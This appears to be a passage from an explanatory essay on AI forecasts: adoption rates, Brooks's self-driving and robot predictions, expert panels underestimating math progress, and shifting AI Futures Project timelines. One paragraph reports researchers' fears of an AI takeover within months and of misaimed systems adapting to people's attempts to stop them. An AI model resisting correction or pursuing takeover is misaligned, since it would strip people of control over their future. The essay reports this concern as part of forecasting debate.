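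In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from other data. He argues that real work at OpenAI and Google is much messier than the tests, and that AI completes far shorter tasks in that work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable detail, so the two sides may disagree partly because they are looking at different companies.

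Naam's argument bears more directly on coping with the unexpected, since plans tend to fail in messy work. The methods that Lifland's team lists extrapolate things like research skill and how much AI speeds up staff, and none measures how a model responds when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

### When the problem becomes pressing

Forecasts of ability don't show when a failure to cope becomes a pressing problem. Some regulators and safety engineers already consider it one, as California's freeway order and Koopman's approval of it show. After the San Francisco blackout, Brooks asked whether the same thing would happen in the city's next big earthquake. The phone network might fail, and gig workers would be looking after themselves. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars, but in an earthquake they would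 have more urgent work. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a power cut. If Brooks's worry is still justified, the date of the first serious failure depends on when the earthquake happens rather than on any trend in AI.

Others, including the UK's AI Security Institute, say the danger depends on how widely people use capable systems. The date for homes depends on robot sales. Brooks cites a robot company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks considers this implausible because no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

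If the chief executive were right, millions of homes would have robots that may lack a safe fallback. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs may make it fall on someone, and Brooks says nobody has yet invented a good solution for humanoids.

The most alarming dates concern a different danger. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland worries humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. They fear systems that competently pursue the wrong aims. Better adaptation would not remove that danger and could make it worse, because such a system would also adapt to people's attempts to stop it. The main overlap between the two problems is that a system must keep to its limits while it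 improvises.

People who expect slow adoption think there is more time. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, says in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world, and that the world's enormous inertia will delay any complete change to society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep important work from AI until it has proved reliable in minor jobs.

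Adoption has been slow on average but very fast in some places. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had no large effect on employment. Help Net Security reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation did less work than its people in June but, by its September report, were logging 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If agents can spread that quickly through one organisation, slow adoption elsewhere gives that organisation no extra time.

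### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made in the years around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true. The march of nines is a likely explanation, because an executive who has seen a good demonstration can easily think the work is finished when it has only started.

His own predictions did better, partly because of how he worded them. In most, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, and still counts as correct if it comes decades late or never. Waymo's taxis in San Francisco are the clearest case of an early arrival, but he argues that the service is not what people had promised.

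In the summer of 2026 he also declared several predictions correct before their deadlines. One was that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He now judges this prediction by a looser standard that allows remote help. He expected Waymo to reach ten major cities in 2026 and did not see how it could reach 50 a year later. By November it was in 13 or 15 metropolitan areas, depending on who was counting, more than he expected but far from 50.

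Brooks says he was too optimistic overall. He had expected the need for elderly care to attract research money, and he now puts robots that help people wash or get out of bed well beyond 2028. He has seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home. He has founded robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows the problem well but has a commercial interest in simpler machines. His record of predictions suggests that physical products tend to arrive later than even a sceptic expects, unless a company finds a way for people to help remotely.

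For problems on a screen, recent panels have made the opposite mistake and underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

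Todd, a member of the panel, was more optimistic than most of the panel, but still too cautious. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts were furthest off on famous unsolved problems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve one until about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take years. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and a mathematician had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a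 computer can check.

Todd blames part of his error on the scale he used. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it gains only two points in the first six months. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 10% after two years, but the score will be 32%. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility that the faster progress of 2024 would continue.

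The panels were much closer on AI's use and effects in the economy than on its mathematics test results. Most members expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the actual 5.7%, and most rightly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now. Their record is therefore weak evidence that their dates for messy or physical work are also too late.

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to judge. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success and four failures among the prominent forecasts it has settled. The failures include forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, which are more likely to be wrong. Todd finds that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months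 usually took six to 18. Such a delay doesn't undermine a forecast about software, but it would matter more to a city that had planned around self-driving cars arriving on time.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario used 2027 because he thought it was the single most likely year. That November, the critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it was unlikely this decade. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

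Less than a year later, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration the group now infers from METR's figures. A surprise this large can justify a large change of mind, but it also suggests that the model was missing something, and the group says it does not yet know what. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He recommends distrusting any plan whose success depends on whether it arrives that year.
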